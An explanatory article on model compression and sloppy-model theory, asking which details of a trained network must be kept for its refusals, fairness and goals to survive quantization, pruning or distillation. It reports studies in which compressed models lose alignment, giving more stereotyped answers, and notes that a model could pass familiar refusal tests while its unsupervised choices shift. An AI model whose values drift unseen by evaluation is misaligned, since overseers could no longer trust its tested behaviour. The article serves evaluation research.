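# Which details of a learned system must be preserved for its goals to survive simplification

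## What does it mean to simplify a learned system?

Model compression replaces a trained machine-learning model with a version that needs less memory or computing time and behaves almost the same. Engineers have a handful of standard methods, and they usually judge the result by its average score on ordinary tests. Those tests barely measure some of the model's dispositions, such as what it refuses, how it treats different groups of people, and what it pursues when nobody has specified the task. Assessing whether these dispositions survive compression requires some background on what a trained model consists of and what each method discards.

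### A trained network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To write, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The largest V4 model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (2026) has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them to compute each token.

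The weights are stored in matrices. Each layer of the network multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result on. These intermediate numbers are called activations. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

Training sets the weights by reducing a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicted. For a language model, the loss on one token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.11 if that probability was 0.9, 0.69 if it was 0.5, and 4.6 if it was 0.01. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, working through a large body of text (33 trillion tokens for DeepSeek's largest model). Compression papers often quote perplexity, which is the exponential of the average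 loss. A perplexity of 2 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

A model fresh from this process predicts text but does not yet consistently help with requests or decline them. Fine-tuning is further training that starts from the existing weights and uses a smaller, selected body of material. DeepSeek's specialist models go through two common kinds: supervised fine-tuning, which trains on examples of good answers, and then reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, the answers are scored, and training makes high-scoring ones more probable. Safety alignment is the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests and otherwise act as its developers intend. It adjusts weights that also serve grammar and chemistry, rather than adding separate rules to the file. Those weights carry no labels that a compression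 program could use to identify which of them matter for refusing.

### Editing the weights

Pruning, quantization and low-rank approximation all alter the trained weights. The table shows the nine weights of a layer with three inputs and three outputs, and how each method changes them. The last column gives the layer's outputs when all three inputs equal 1, so each output is the sum of a row of weights.

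| Version | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.82, 0.39, 0.21 | 0.38, 0.23, 0.08 | −0.41, −0.18, −0.12 | 1.42, 0.69, −0.71 |
| Pruned | 0.82, 0.39, 0.21 | 0.38, 0.23, 0 | −0.41, 0, 0 | 1.42, 0.61, −0.41 |
| Quantized to 4 bits | 0.75, 0.375, 0.1875 | 0.375, 0.25, 0.0625 | −0.375, −0.1875, −0.125 | 1.31, 0.69, −0.69 |
| Low-rank (rank 1) | 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 | −0.4, −0.2, −0.1 | 1.40, 0.70, −0.70 |

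**Pruning** sets some weights, or whole components of the network, to zero. Here, pruning every weight smaller than 0.2 in absolute value removes three of the nine. How much harm this does depends on the input. If the incoming activations are (1, 0, 0), the pruned layer gives exactly the original outputs, but if they are (0, 0, 1), two of the three outputs drop to zero. Many pruning methods therefore run a sample of inputs, called the calibration data, through the network before choosing what to remove. SparseGPT, which *Dynamics as Code* (2026) lists as an established method, solves a regression problem to find a matrix with many zeros whose outputs on the calibration data stay close to the original ones. The survey *Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2026) describes another option, which is to prune a little, retrain to recover accuracy, and prune again.

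**Quantization** stores each weight in fewer bits, rounding it to one of a few permitted values. Developers commonly train with 16 bits or more per weight, whereas 4 bits allow only sixteen codes. The example in the table follows MXFP4, one of the formats that *QATFactory* (2026) supports. Each block of 32 weights shares an 8-bit scale factor, which is always a power of two, and each weight has a 4-bit code for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6 with a plus or minus sign. With a scale of one eighth, the largest available value is 0.75, so 0.82 becomes 0.75, while 0.39 and 0.38 both become 0.375. Counting the shared scale, the format uses 4.25 bits per weight.

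Post-training quantization rounds the weights once, after training. Quantization-aware training simulates the rounding during training. In DeepSeek's version, the training program keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, rounds it to 4 bits at each step, computes the loss with the rounded weights, and applies the update to the 32-bit copy. The network thus adapts to the rounded weights it will have when deployed.

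**Low-rank approximation** replaces a matrix with the product of thinner ones. In the example, multiplying the column (1, 0.5, −0.5) by the row (0.8, 0.4, 0.2) reproduces all nine weights to within 0.03, and storing the two takes only six numbers. The reduction is greater for larger matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, while a rank-64 version needs about 524,000 numbers, roughly 3% as many. The method works well only when the matrix's rows are close to mixtures of a few patterns. Engineers now often add a small low-rank correction to a matrix they have already quantized.

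Simplifying a learned system relies on the fact that some combinations of its weights, called sloppy directions, can change a great deal with little effect on the outputs. Other combinations are called stiff directions, because even a small change to them alters the outputs a lot.

### Building a new model from the old one's outputs

**Distillation** trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Suppose the teacher has a 90% chance of declining a borderline request and a 10% chance of complying. A single sampled answer would most likely show the student only a refusal, while the full distribution would also show the 10% chance of complying. If the student currently has a 70% chance of declining and a 30% chance of complying, training needs a number that measures the gap between the two distributions.

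The usual number is the KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For each outcome, take the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, weight it by the probability in the first distribution, and add up:

KL(teacher ‖ student) = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.3) = 0.226 − 0.110 = 0.116 nats.

A nat is the unit of measurement used with natural logarithms. The divergence is zero only when the distributions are identical, and it depends on their order, so putting the student first gives 0.154 nats for the same pair. The teacher-first form penalizes a student most heavily for neglecting what the teacher often does, while the student-first form penalizes it for doing what the teacher rarely does. DeepSeek uses the student-first form. The student writes its own texts, and at each token the loss compares its probabilities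 over the entire vocabulary with a teacher's. More than ten specialist teachers train one student this way. The purpose is to merge their skills, and the method doesn't require the student to be smaller.

KL divergence is just as useful for comparing an edited model with its original. Either way, the published figure is an average over a particular set of inputs and may not hold for other kinds of input.

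An edited model is easier to compare with the original than a distilled one. After pruning or rounding, each weight still has a counterpart in the original, so a researcher can subtract one model from the other and study what the difference does. A distilled student may have a different number of layers and a different starting point, in which case only the outputs used in training link it to the teacher. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, calls distillation a "lossy projection" for this reason. The training objective constrains only the signals measured on the sampled inputs, so a student can match the teacher there and differ elsewhere, for instance in which requests it refuses.

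Some models fall between the two. Bonsai-27B stores each of its main weights in a single bit. Its makers produced it by retraining the open model Qwen3.6-27B, and it has the same architecture. Ferrara (2026), in *QuantiBias*, found that only a small fraction of the 1-bit weights match what direct rounding would have produced, so most of the weights' content is new.

### How common compressed models are

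Compressed models are routine in 2026, both on phones and in data centres. The model card of *Kimi K3*, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lists MXFP4 as its weight format, with quantization-aware training from the supervised fine-tuning stage onward. The blogger Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 terabytes. That is about 4.5 bits per weight; at 16 bits per weight, the download would have been 5.6 terabytes. DeepSeek's V4 models also store their expert weights, the interchangeable blocks that take up much of the memory, in 4 bits.

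In *Gemma 4 QAT models*, Google announced versions of its open Gemma 4 models for phones and laptops. The smallest fits in about a gigabyte, with some parts at 2 bits. Apple (2025) reported using 2-bit quantization-aware training for an on-device model of about 3 billion parameters. Its 2026 generation has five models, some running on phones and some on servers, and Apple says only that the same technique compressed them "substantially". None of these documents gives the share of AI use that runs on compressed models, and developers of closed models don't have to disclose how they serve them.

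A developer that ships 4-bit weights, as Moonshot does, can test the same model that people will run. But Ferrara points out that developers of open models usually evaluate a release at full precision, while users often run a quantized build that never went through those evaluations. A build's name is also an unreliable guide to its precision. Ferrara measured the files of two builds labelled "3-bit" and found 4.01 and 4.31 bits per weight, because some components stay at higher precision.

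### Where benchmarks and values come apart

How much of its ability a compressed model appears to keep depends on the test. *UniComp* (2026) compared pruning, quantization and distillation, and found that one pruned version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B kept 84% of the original's performance on knowledge questions but only 40% on reasoning. Changes in behaviour that reflects values can be even harder to notice, because ordinary benchmarks do not test that behaviour at all.

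*Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) tested three models on multiple-choice questions about social groups in which the text does not settle the answer and "unknown" is correct. When quantized to 3 bits, the models gave stereotyped answers to between 6% and 21% of the items that had shown no bias at full precision. Perplexity rose by less than 11% for the most resilient model, an increase an engineer might well accept.

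Ferrara used a more open-ended test, in which the model had to continue an article that begins with a stereotype. At full precision, Qwen3.6-27B challenged, corrected or declined the stereotype in 85.6% of its answers. Compression down to 4.0 bits per weight barely changed that share, and the same was true for Google's Gemma-4-31B. At 2.8 bits and below, the share fell by 25 to 54 points. In the two heavily compressed models that still wrote proper continuations, it fell by about 28 points, while results on the standard checks (refusal of harmful requests and multiple-choice bias) worsened by at most 8 points.

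The stability at 4 bits is encouraging for the formats that developers now ship, but the evidence comes from two models of around 30 billion parameters and one kind of behaviour. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, examined individual answers from 50 quantized versions of ten smaller models, most of them at 4 bits. Up to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased even where the overall bias score showed no significant change, because switches in opposite directions cancelled out. Many of these answers were probably near-ties, where a switch is weak evidence of a changed value. Answers the original model was very unsure about changed 10 to 20% of the time, while confident ones changed less than 2% of the time on most tests. But the shifts also differed between social groups, with bias up to 18.6% worse for some and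 14.1% better for others, which an average over all groups hides.

Most experiments on compression and values count refusals, biased answers or stated preferences (what a model says it would choose when asked). These counts are only proxies for a system's goals, and they can change for reasons that have little to do with those goals. In Ferrara's test, the 2.79-bit build of Qwen rebutted the stereotype 25 points less often than the original. But 26% of its answers merely repeated the opening they were supposed to continue, and among the rest the drop was only 3 points, so most of the loss came from failing to continue the text. The opposite error is also possible, since a model might keep refusing familiar harmful requests even though its choices in a long, unsupervised task had changed.

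## Why can complex scientific models be simplified at all?

The distinction between stiff and sloppy directions comes from physics and from systems biology, which studies living cells as networks of reacting molecules. Researchers in these fields build models with dozens of unknown parameters, such as reaction rates, and adjust the parameters until the model fits the measurements. Very different parameter values often fit about equally well, yet the models still predict new experiments, and a much smaller model can sometimes replace them. The theory of sloppy models, which the physicist James Sethna and his collaborators have developed since the early 2000s, explains how models can predict well even when the measurements leave many parameter values uncertain. Under this theory, researchers must decide which predictions a smaller model has to keep before they simplify the original.

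### A model with two parameters

Quinn, Abbott and colleagues (2021), in *Information geometry of multiparameter models*, introduce the theory with a sum of two decaying exponentials:

y(t) = exp(−at) + exp(−bt)

This could describe how much is left, after time t, of two radioactive substances that start in equal amounts and decay at rates a and b. Suppose the true rates are a = 1 and b = 1.2, and an experimenter measures the total at t = 1, 2 and 3, each time with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. (Errors of that size would swamp the signal, but they keep the arithmetic simple.)

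The Fisher information matrix measures how strongly a small change of the parameters, in any direction, changes the probabilities that a model gives to the possible observations. If θ stands for the parameters and p(x) for the probability of observing x, the entry for parameters i and j is

Fᵢⱼ = Σₓ p(x) × (∂ln p(x)/∂θᵢ) × (∂ln p(x)/∂θⱼ).

After a small change δ of the parameters, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is approximately ½ Σ Fᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ. When the measurement errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, each entry reduces to a product of slopes, added up over the measurements m:

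Fᵢⱼ = Σₘ (∂yₘ/∂θᵢ) × (∂yₘ/∂θⱼ).

In the example, raising a lowers the three predictions at rates of 0.368, 0.271 and 0.149, and raising b lowers them at rates of 0.301, 0.181 and 0.082. Multiplying the rates for each prediction and adding the products gives 0.231 for a with itself, 0.130 for b with itself and 0.172 for a with b. The two sets of rates are nearly proportional, so changing a affects the predictions in much the same way as changing b.

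The matrix has two perpendicular directions, called eigenvectors, each with an eigenvalue that gives the squared change in the predictions per unit step in that direction. The stiff direction, (0.80, 0.60), has eigenvalue 0.360 and raises or lowers both rates together. The sloppy direction, (0.60, −0.80), has eigenvalue 0.0013 and raises one rate while lowering the other, so the sum hardly changes. The table gives the predictions after a step of length 0.1 in each direction.

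| Setting | a | b | y(1) | y(2) | y(3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.669 | 0.226 | 0.077 |
| Stiff step | 1.08 | 1.26 | 0.623 | 0.196 | 0.062 |
| Sloppy step | 1.06 | 1.12 | 0.673 | 0.226 | 0.076 |

Suppose the experimenter wants to know only the slower rate, a. The sloppy step raises it by 0.06, nearly as much as the stiff step's 0.08. In the sum, the change in b compensates for the change in a, but that doesn't help when a is the only quantity of interest. *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models* (Gutenkunst, Casey and colleagues, 2007) gives a formula for the uncertainty of any prediction from a fitted model. For a, the formula squares a's share of each direction, divides by that direction's eigenvalue and adds the results: 0.64/0.360 + 0.36/0.001285 ≈ 1.8 + 280. The sloppy direction accounts for more than 99% of the variance. With measurement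 errors of 0.01 instead of 1, the experimenter could predict y(1.5) to within about 0.007 but would know a only to within about 0.17.

The total at late times also depends on the slower rate, because the faster-decaying substance disappears first. The sloppy step lowers y by 25% at t = 10, although it changes the three measured values by about 1% or less.

A simplified model's "quantities of interest" are the predictions it has to preserve. A simplification can drop the sloppy direction with little loss of accuracy if these are y(1), y(2) and y(3), but not if they include a itself or the percentage error at t = 10.

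### The same pattern in many fields

The contrast is far greater in models with more parameters. Gutenkunst and colleagues computed the eigenvalues for models of growth-factor signalling, receptor dynamics and daily biological rhythms. In each model, the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest. Sensitivity is proportional to the square root of the eigenvalue, so the predictions were over a thousand times more sensitive to parameter changes in some directions than in others. A sum of 48 exponentials had a similar spread of eigenvalues, but fitting a flat plane to data gave eigenvalues that were all roughly the same size.

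*Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (Transtrum, Machta and colleagues, 2015) describes the eigenvalues in a typical spectrum as spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so each is smaller than the one before by a similar factor. Seventeen systems-biology models showed this pattern. Quinn and colleagues add examples from power grids, particle accelerators, combustion, the cosmic microwave background and the oxidation of meat. These models aren't a random sample from all of science, so they don't establish how common sloppiness is, but the range of subjects makes it unlikely that the pattern comes from a peculiarity of one field.

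Because the eigenvalues are evenly spread, no natural gap separates the parameters that matter from the rest, so where to cut depends on how accurate the predictions have to be. Some directions are practically impossible to measure, though. For a sum of 26 exponentials, Quinn and colleagues put the smallest eigenvalue at about 10⁻⁵⁰, and measuring that direction would take more repetitions of the experiment than there have been seconds since the universe began.

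This explains how a model can predict well when its parameters are almost unknown. Fitting the data constrains the stiff parameter combinations tightly and the sloppy ones only weakly. Transtrum and colleagues point out that a new prediction is reliable as long as it depends on the same stiff combinations as the data. In the example, y(1.5) meets that condition, but a does not.

Most individual parameters may still matter in a model with many sloppy directions. Gutenkunst and colleagues found that very few single parameters coincide with a sloppy direction. In the two-rate model, changing a alone moves the predictions about 80% as far as a step of the same length in a stiff direction, and only a matching change in b cancels the effect. Pruning a weight by setting it to zero also changes a single parameter, so it may well be harmful unless other weights shift to compensate, as the regression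 in SparseGPT allows them to.

### Hyperribbons and smoothness

The eigenvalues describe only small changes around one setting of the parameters. The model manifold is the set of a model's predictions for all possible settings. In the two-rate example, each setting gives three numbers, y(1), y(2) and y(3), which are the coordinates of a point in space. As a and b range from zero to infinity, these points form a curved surface. A model with more parameters and more measurements has a manifold of more dimensions, built the same way.

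Researchers measure the manifold's widths by starting at one point and following geodesics, the straightest possible paths on a curved surface, until they reach an edge. In sloppy models, each width is smaller than the last by a roughly constant factor, as with the eigenvalues. Physicists call this shape a hyperribbon, because a ribbon's length, width and thickness also differ greatly from one another. If most of the widths are smaller than the accuracy needed, a model with a few parameters can cover nearly the whole manifold.

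Quinn and colleagues attribute this shape to smoothness. Suppose that every curve a model can produce has the form y(t) = c₀ + c₁t + c₂t² + ..., with coefficients between −1 and 1, and that measurements are taken only at times between −0.5 and 0.5. The term with tᵏ can then contribute at most 0.5ᵏ, a limit that halves with each further term. All the terms after the first ten together add less than 0.002. However many parameters the model has, its predictions on that interval therefore stay within 0.002 of a curve with ten coefficients. As a result, fixing the curve at a few points leaves little room for it to vary between them.

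The full proof needs weaker assumptions and shows that the widths must shrink at least geometrically, at a rate set by how smooth the predictions are. Quinn and colleagues illustrate this result with models of decaying exponentials, the speed of an enzyme reaction and the number of people infected in an epidemic. The manifolds of all three models fit inside the same thin ellipsoid.

A mix of very fast and very slow processes in these systems can add to the spread but isn't necessary for it. According to Quinn and colleagues, a sloppy model of a biological network stays sloppy when every rate constant is set to one.

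The proof covers models fitted by least squares whose predictions vary smoothly with something the experimenter controls, such as time or temperature. Outside that class, the evidence for hyperribbons comes from worked cases, and whether neural networks have similar spectra has to be measured.

### What coarse-graining compresses

Physicists had long known that large-scale behaviour can be simple even when the small-scale details are complicated. The flow of water, for example, depends on its density and viscosity, and hardly at all on other facts about its molecules. In *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (2013), Machta, Chachra and colleagues connected this to sloppiness by computing Fisher information matrices for two standard models while making the observations coarser and coarser.

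In their first model, particles hop along a line of sites. Seven parameters give the probabilities that a particle stays put or jumps one, two or three sites to either side in one time step. An observer who sees the particles after a single step can measure each probability separately. All seven eigenvalues are equal, so the model is not sloppy.

After several steps, each particle's position is the combined result of many jumps, so the distribution of particles approaches a bell curve whatever the individual jump probabilities were. The overall rate at which particles appear or vanish and their average drift become easier to measure as time passes. The diffusion constant, which sets the width of the curve, becomes somewhat harder to measure. The combinations of probabilities that control finer features of the curve, such as its asymmetry, become harder to measure even more quickly. The standard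 diffusion equation contains only the overall rate, the drift and the diffusion constant, which is why it works for so many different kinds of microscopic motion.

The second model was the Ising model of a magnet, a grid of sites that each point up or down and influence their neighbours. Machta and colleagues used a 64 by 64 grid with 13 parameters, held at the critical point, where fluctuations occur at every scale. They then restricted the observations to half of the sites, then a quarter, and so on, without altering the magnet. The two eigenvalues for the temperature and the external magnetic field, which govern patterns across the whole grid, barely shrank. The other eigenvalues fell with each round of coarsening, because an observer can measure the corresponding parameter combinations only by seeing sites close together.

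Coarse-graining therefore preserves the parameter combinations that affect what can still be observed and compresses the rest. In both models, sloppiness appeared only with the coarser observations. Machta and colleagues likewise expect biological models to be sloppy when experiments probe collective behaviour, but see no reason to expect a hierarchy when each experiment isolates one parameter. An average benchmark score is also a coarse observation, so a parameter change that barely affects the score may clearly change individual answers.

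### Removing one parameter at a time

A list of eigenvalues shows that a smaller model may exist, but not what that model is. The manifold boundary approximation method finds simpler models by searching the edges of the manifold. A well-known example of such an edge in physics is the limit where the speed of light goes to infinity, which turns special relativity into Newtonian mechanics and removes one constant.

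The surface in the two-rate example has an edge where a and b are equal, and there the model becomes 2 exp(−ct), with a single parameter. With c = 1.093, this smaller model reproduces y(1), y(2) and y(3) to within 0.002. But its rate is 9% higher than the slower of the two original rates, and its value at t = 10 is 30% too low.

*Bridging Mechanistic and Phenomenological Models of Complex Biological Systems* (Transtrum and Qiu, 2015) demonstrates the method on an enzyme reaction. An enzyme E binds a substrate S to form a complex C, which either separates back into E and S or releases a product P. The three parameters are the rates of binding (f), unbinding (r) and conversion (c). The quantities of interest are the amounts of product at times 5, 10 and 15.

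The first step is to compute the Fisher information matrix at the current parameter values and find the direction with the smallest eigenvalue. Transtrum and Qiu use the logarithms of the rates, so moving in any direction changes the rates by percentages. At their starting point, the sloppiest direction raises f strongly, raises c by less and lowers r slightly, a combination with no obvious chemical meaning.

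The second step is to follow a geodesic that starts in this direction. A computer solves a differential equation for the path and recomputes the matrix along the way. The sloppiest direction gradually turns, and the smallest eigenvalue approaches zero, which indicates an edge. In this case, f and r both go to infinity while their ratio stays finite.

The third step is to work out what the equations become in that limit. Binding happens at the rate f[E][S] and unbinding at the rate r[C], where the square brackets stand for concentrations. If both rate constants are enormous, the two flows must balance almost instantly, so [C] = [E][S]/K, with K = r/f. The total amount of enzyme, E₀, is the sum of [E] and [C], which gives [C] = E₀[S]/(K + [S]). The product then forms at the rate

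d[P]/dt = c E₀[S]/(K + [S]).

The three parameters have become two, c and K, and the result is the Michaelis–Menten equation. Michaelis and Menten derived it in 1913 by assuming that binding and unbinding were in equilibrium. The method leads to the same assumption because the chosen predictions hardly depend on how large the binding and unbinding rates are. The real rates therefore need not be huge (here they started at about 2.7 and 1.6).

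The fourth step is to adjust the remaining parameters until the smaller model matches the original's quantities of interest as closely as possible. The procedure then repeats, removing one parameter per round, until removing another would make the model too inaccurate.

The result can depend on the starting point. From a different one, Transtrum and Qiu reached an edge where r goes to zero and binding becomes irreversible, which is another approximation biochemists already knew.

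### From 48 parameters to one

Transtrum and Qiu then applied the method to a model of the epidermal growth factor receptor (EGFR) signalling pathway. The model has 48 parameters and describes how rat cells respond to two hormones, epidermal growth factor (EGF) and nerve growth factor (NGF). The last protein in the chain, ERK, carries the signal to the nucleus. ERK activity rises after EGF arrives and then falls back towards its starting level, a behaviour called adaptation, whereas after NGF it stays high. This difference helps determine what type of cell develops.

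Transtrum and Qiu reduced the model for four successively narrower sets of quantities of interest.

| Quantities of interest | Parameters left |
|---|---|
| All the molecules in the model | 18 |
| Only the molecules measured in the original experiments | 12 |
| Only ERK, after EGF or NGF | 6 |
| Only ERK, after EGF | 4 |

The four remaining parameters are enough to describe an adaptation curve. They correspond roughly to how fast the curve rises, how wide and high its peak is, and where it settles. Removing any more produced statistically significant errors. Transtrum and Qiu removed more anyway, requiring only that the response still rise and fall in the right general way. That left two parameters, one of which only sets the unit of time. The other, τ, compares the time the system takes to recover with the time it takes to respond, and is about 1.6 for this pathway.

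The single-parameter result is valid, but it meets a weaker requirement than the 4-parameter one. In both models, each parameter is an explicit combination of the original reaction rates and concentrations, so a biologist can work out how a mutation that changes one rate would alter the overall response.

The step from six parameters to four is the most instructive about goals. The two removed parameters belong to a branch of the pathway that only NGF activates, so the method is correct by its own standard to remove the whole branch once NGF is no longer among the conditions of interest. The 4-parameter model reproduces the response to EGF within the tolerance, but it no longer contains the mechanism behind the cell's response to NGF, and no test that uses only EGF could reveal that the mechanism is missing.

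### The choice the method leaves open

*Manifold boundaries give "gray-box" approximations of complex models* (Transtrum, 2016) acknowledges this dependence. The modeller chooses the quantities of interest before the first step of the procedure, and there is no general rule for choosing them. They may be predictions for which data exist, predictions that matter to someone but for which no data exist, or a small set chosen to isolate one behaviour. Transtrum and Qiu, who invented the method, likewise say that it can be used to work out what follows from different choices but not which choice is correct.

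The modeller also chooses a tolerance for each prediction, because the Fisher matrix measures changes relative to the error the modeller will accept. Tightening the tolerance on one prediction stiffens every parameter direction that affects it. Leaving a prediction out is equivalent to giving it an infinite tolerance, and giving it little weight in an average, as happens with the response to a rare input, has nearly the same effect.

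Small changes to the list of measurements usually do little harm. Transtrum and Qiu argue that measuring the same molecules at different times stretches or squeezes the manifold but leaves its edges in the same arrangement, so the same simplified models remain available. Dropping a molecule or a stimulus can flatten whole dimensions of the manifold, and the reduced model may then be very different. For an AI system, this suggests that adding a few test questions of a familiar kind would matter less than leaving out a whole kind of situation.

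The procedure won't scale to a modern language model. Transtrum reports using it on differential-equation models with hundreds of parameters, and a person still has to recognise each limit and rewrite the equations. Some models have no suitable edges, and a geodesic can bend away and miss the edge it should reach. The method does work for a single artificial neuron, turning its gradual response into an all-or-nothing threshold. Large networks need less demanding ways to find directions that can be discarded, but their developers must also decide first what to keep.

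### Objections to the concept

Critics have argued that sloppiness is partly an artefact of how a modeller writes down the parameters. Transtrum and colleagues concede this about the eigenvalues, which change when the unit of one rate is changed from hertz to kilohertz, even though the model's predictions stay the same. In the two-rate model, measuring a per second and b per millisecond raises the ratio of the eigenvalues from 280 to about 37 million. Stretching the coordinates suitably would instead lower the ratio to 1, and the sloppiness would seem to vanish.

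Calling a direction sloppy means comparing the distance between predictions with the distance between parameter settings. The usual definition assumes, without saying so, that the distance between parameter settings is ordinary straight-line distance. *The Geometry of Sloppiness* (Dufresne, Harrington and Raman, 2016) identifies this unstated assumption as the problem and proposes making the choice of distance an explicit part of the definition.

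Modellers commonly use logarithms of the parameters to remove the effect of units, but this is only a partial solution because the logarithm is still a choice. The widths of the manifold are a better, though still partial, solution because they depend only on the predictions, so relabelling the parameters doesn't change them. Model compression also has a natural reference distance, which is the size of the change that a method makes. Rounding to 4 bits, for example, moves each weight by a calculable amount, and what matters is how far a move of that size shifts the quantities of interest.

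How sloppy a model is also depends on what is measured, when and how precisely. In *Sloppy models can be identifiable*, Chis, Banga and Balsa-Canto (2014) simulated a chain of 14 reactions with 16 parameters. With 56 measurements of only the first and last substances in the chain, the eigenvalues spanned about 20 orders of magnitude. With 56 measurements spread across all 14 substances, they spanned about six. A model of ethanol production was less sloppy with 30 well-timed samples than with 60 evenly spaced ones. Machta and colleagues likewise found that their hopping model was sloppy or not depending on when the observer looked.

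Chis and colleagues mainly disputed the inference that the parameters of a sloppy model cannot be determined. A parameter is structurally identifiable if perfect, noise-free data would fix its value, either uniquely or at least among nearby values. Dufresne and colleagues give an example of a parameter that fails this test. A person picks one of two biased coins at random and tosses it four times. If both coins have the same bias, no number of repetitions will reveal how often the person picks the first one. The direction in parameter space that changes only this frequency has an eigenvalue of exactly zero, whereas a merely sloppy direction has a small but nonzero one.

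Chis and colleagues checked six sloppy models, including the 48-parameter growth-factor model, and found all of them structurally identifiable, at least locally. Real data can also be good enough to estimate the parameters precisely. In the chain of 14 reactions, extra experiments designed for this purpose reduced the average parameter uncertainty to 4.7% and the worst to 10.5%, although the model stayed sloppy.

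The two findings are compatible because sloppiness depends on the ratio of the eigenvalues, whereas identifiability depends on their absolute size. In the two-rate example, cutting the measurement error a thousandfold multiplies both eigenvalues by a million. Their ratio is still 280, but the experimenter now knows the slower rate to within 0.017. Quinn and colleagues give the example of the standard model of cosmology, which is sloppy when fitted to the cosmic microwave background, even though the measurements are precise enough to determine all its parameters.

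Defenders of the theory reply that determining every parameter can take a very large number of experiments and is often unnecessary for predicting collective behaviour. This is a fair reason to make predictions with loosely known parameters, but it does not justify deleting every parameter direction with a relatively small eigenvalue. A direction can be thousands of times less influential than the stiffest one and still change a prediction by more than its user can accept.

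## Are trained neural networks sloppy in the same sense?

Trained neural networks resemble sloppy models in that a few directions in the space of their weights strongly affect the outputs, while nearly all the others have very little effect. The causes seem to differ, though. A model of a chemical reaction is insensitive to many of its parameters because it can only produce smooth curves. A large network can produce almost any output, and its insensitivity comes largely from the structure of its training data and from redundant weights. A direction that has little effect on the outputs for one kind of input may therefore have a strong effect for another.

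### The Fisher matrix and the Hessian

Most measurements of large networks use the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. It is closely related to the Fisher information matrix. A network with two weights is enough to show how the two matrices differ. The network multiplies its input by u and then by v, so an input of 1 gives the output uv. Suppose u = 2, v = 1, and the loss is ½(uv − y)², where y is the target.

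As in the two-rate model, each entry of the Fisher matrix is a product of two slopes. The output has a slope of 1 in u and 2 in v, so the entries are 1 for u with itself, 4 for v with itself and 2 for u with v, whatever the target y is. The Hessian is the same except that its entry for u with v also includes the error, uv − y.

| Target | Error | Fisher eigenvalues | Hessian eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
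| 2 | 0 | 5 and 0 | 5 and 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 5 and 0 | 4.30 and 0.70 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 and 0 | 5.85 and −0.85 |

The matrices coincide when the network fits its target. Otherwise the Hessian can have negative eigenvalues, which a Fisher matrix never has.

Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Data*, use the general version of this split. It divides the Hessian into the Gauss–Newton matrix, which comes from the slopes of the outputs, and a part that depends on the remaining errors. For squared error and the usual loss of a language model, the Gauss–Newton matrix equals the Fisher matrix. Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto (2026), in *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data*, note that the Gauss–Newton matrix approximates the Hessian more closely as the loss falls during training.

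The two matrices agree exactly if the loss is the KL divergence between the trained model's own predictions and those of an altered copy. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) use this loss in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. It suits compression because it measures how far the altered copy departs from the original, even where the original was wrong.

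### What the spectra look like

In the late 2010s, Sagun, Ghorbani, Papyan and their colleagues computed Hessian spectra for networks that were small by today's standards. They found many eigenvalues close to zero and a few large outliers, as *Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* (2026) recounts.

Researchers have since extended these measurements to models a thousand times larger or more. The Hessian of a model with 70 billion weights has about 5 × 10²¹ entries, too many to store, but a program can multiply it by a vector without constructing the full matrix. The program moves the weights slightly along the vector, computes the gradient of the loss, does the same in the opposite direction, and divides the difference between the gradients by the distance between the two settings. Repeating the multiplication a few times gives an approximate distribution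 of the eigenvalues.

*HessFormer* (Granziol, 2025) applied this kind of method to a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek. On news text, almost all the directions had an estimated eigenvalue of about 0.000001, while the largest eigenvalues were above 20,000. The directions outside this central mass made up less than a billionth of the total, which would be a few dozen out of 70 billion. These figures are rough because the calculation used only a handful of multiplications and one random starting vector. On Wikipedia text, the central mass appeared at about 0.01 instead. Granziol notes that the method cannot distinguish eigenvalues that are exactly zero from ones that are tiny.

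Some outliers were large and negative, which is odd for a trained model because it means a small change to the weights would lower the loss quickly. The choice of text may explain part of this. For Pythia-12B, whose training data are public, the negative outliers disappeared when Granziol used more text from the training data, but remained on text from outside it. In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) again found large negative eigenvalues, this time in OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open model, but they treat the result as only indicative because OpenAI has not published the training data.

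The inputs also affect the outliers in other ways. When Granziol fed random data to a trained model with 1.5 billion parameters, the model's spectrum had a peak near zero and no outliers. With news articles, the same weights produced clear outliers, and more of them as the sample grew. Stiffness therefore depends on both the network and the set of inputs, so a list of stiff directions means little without the inputs used to compute it.

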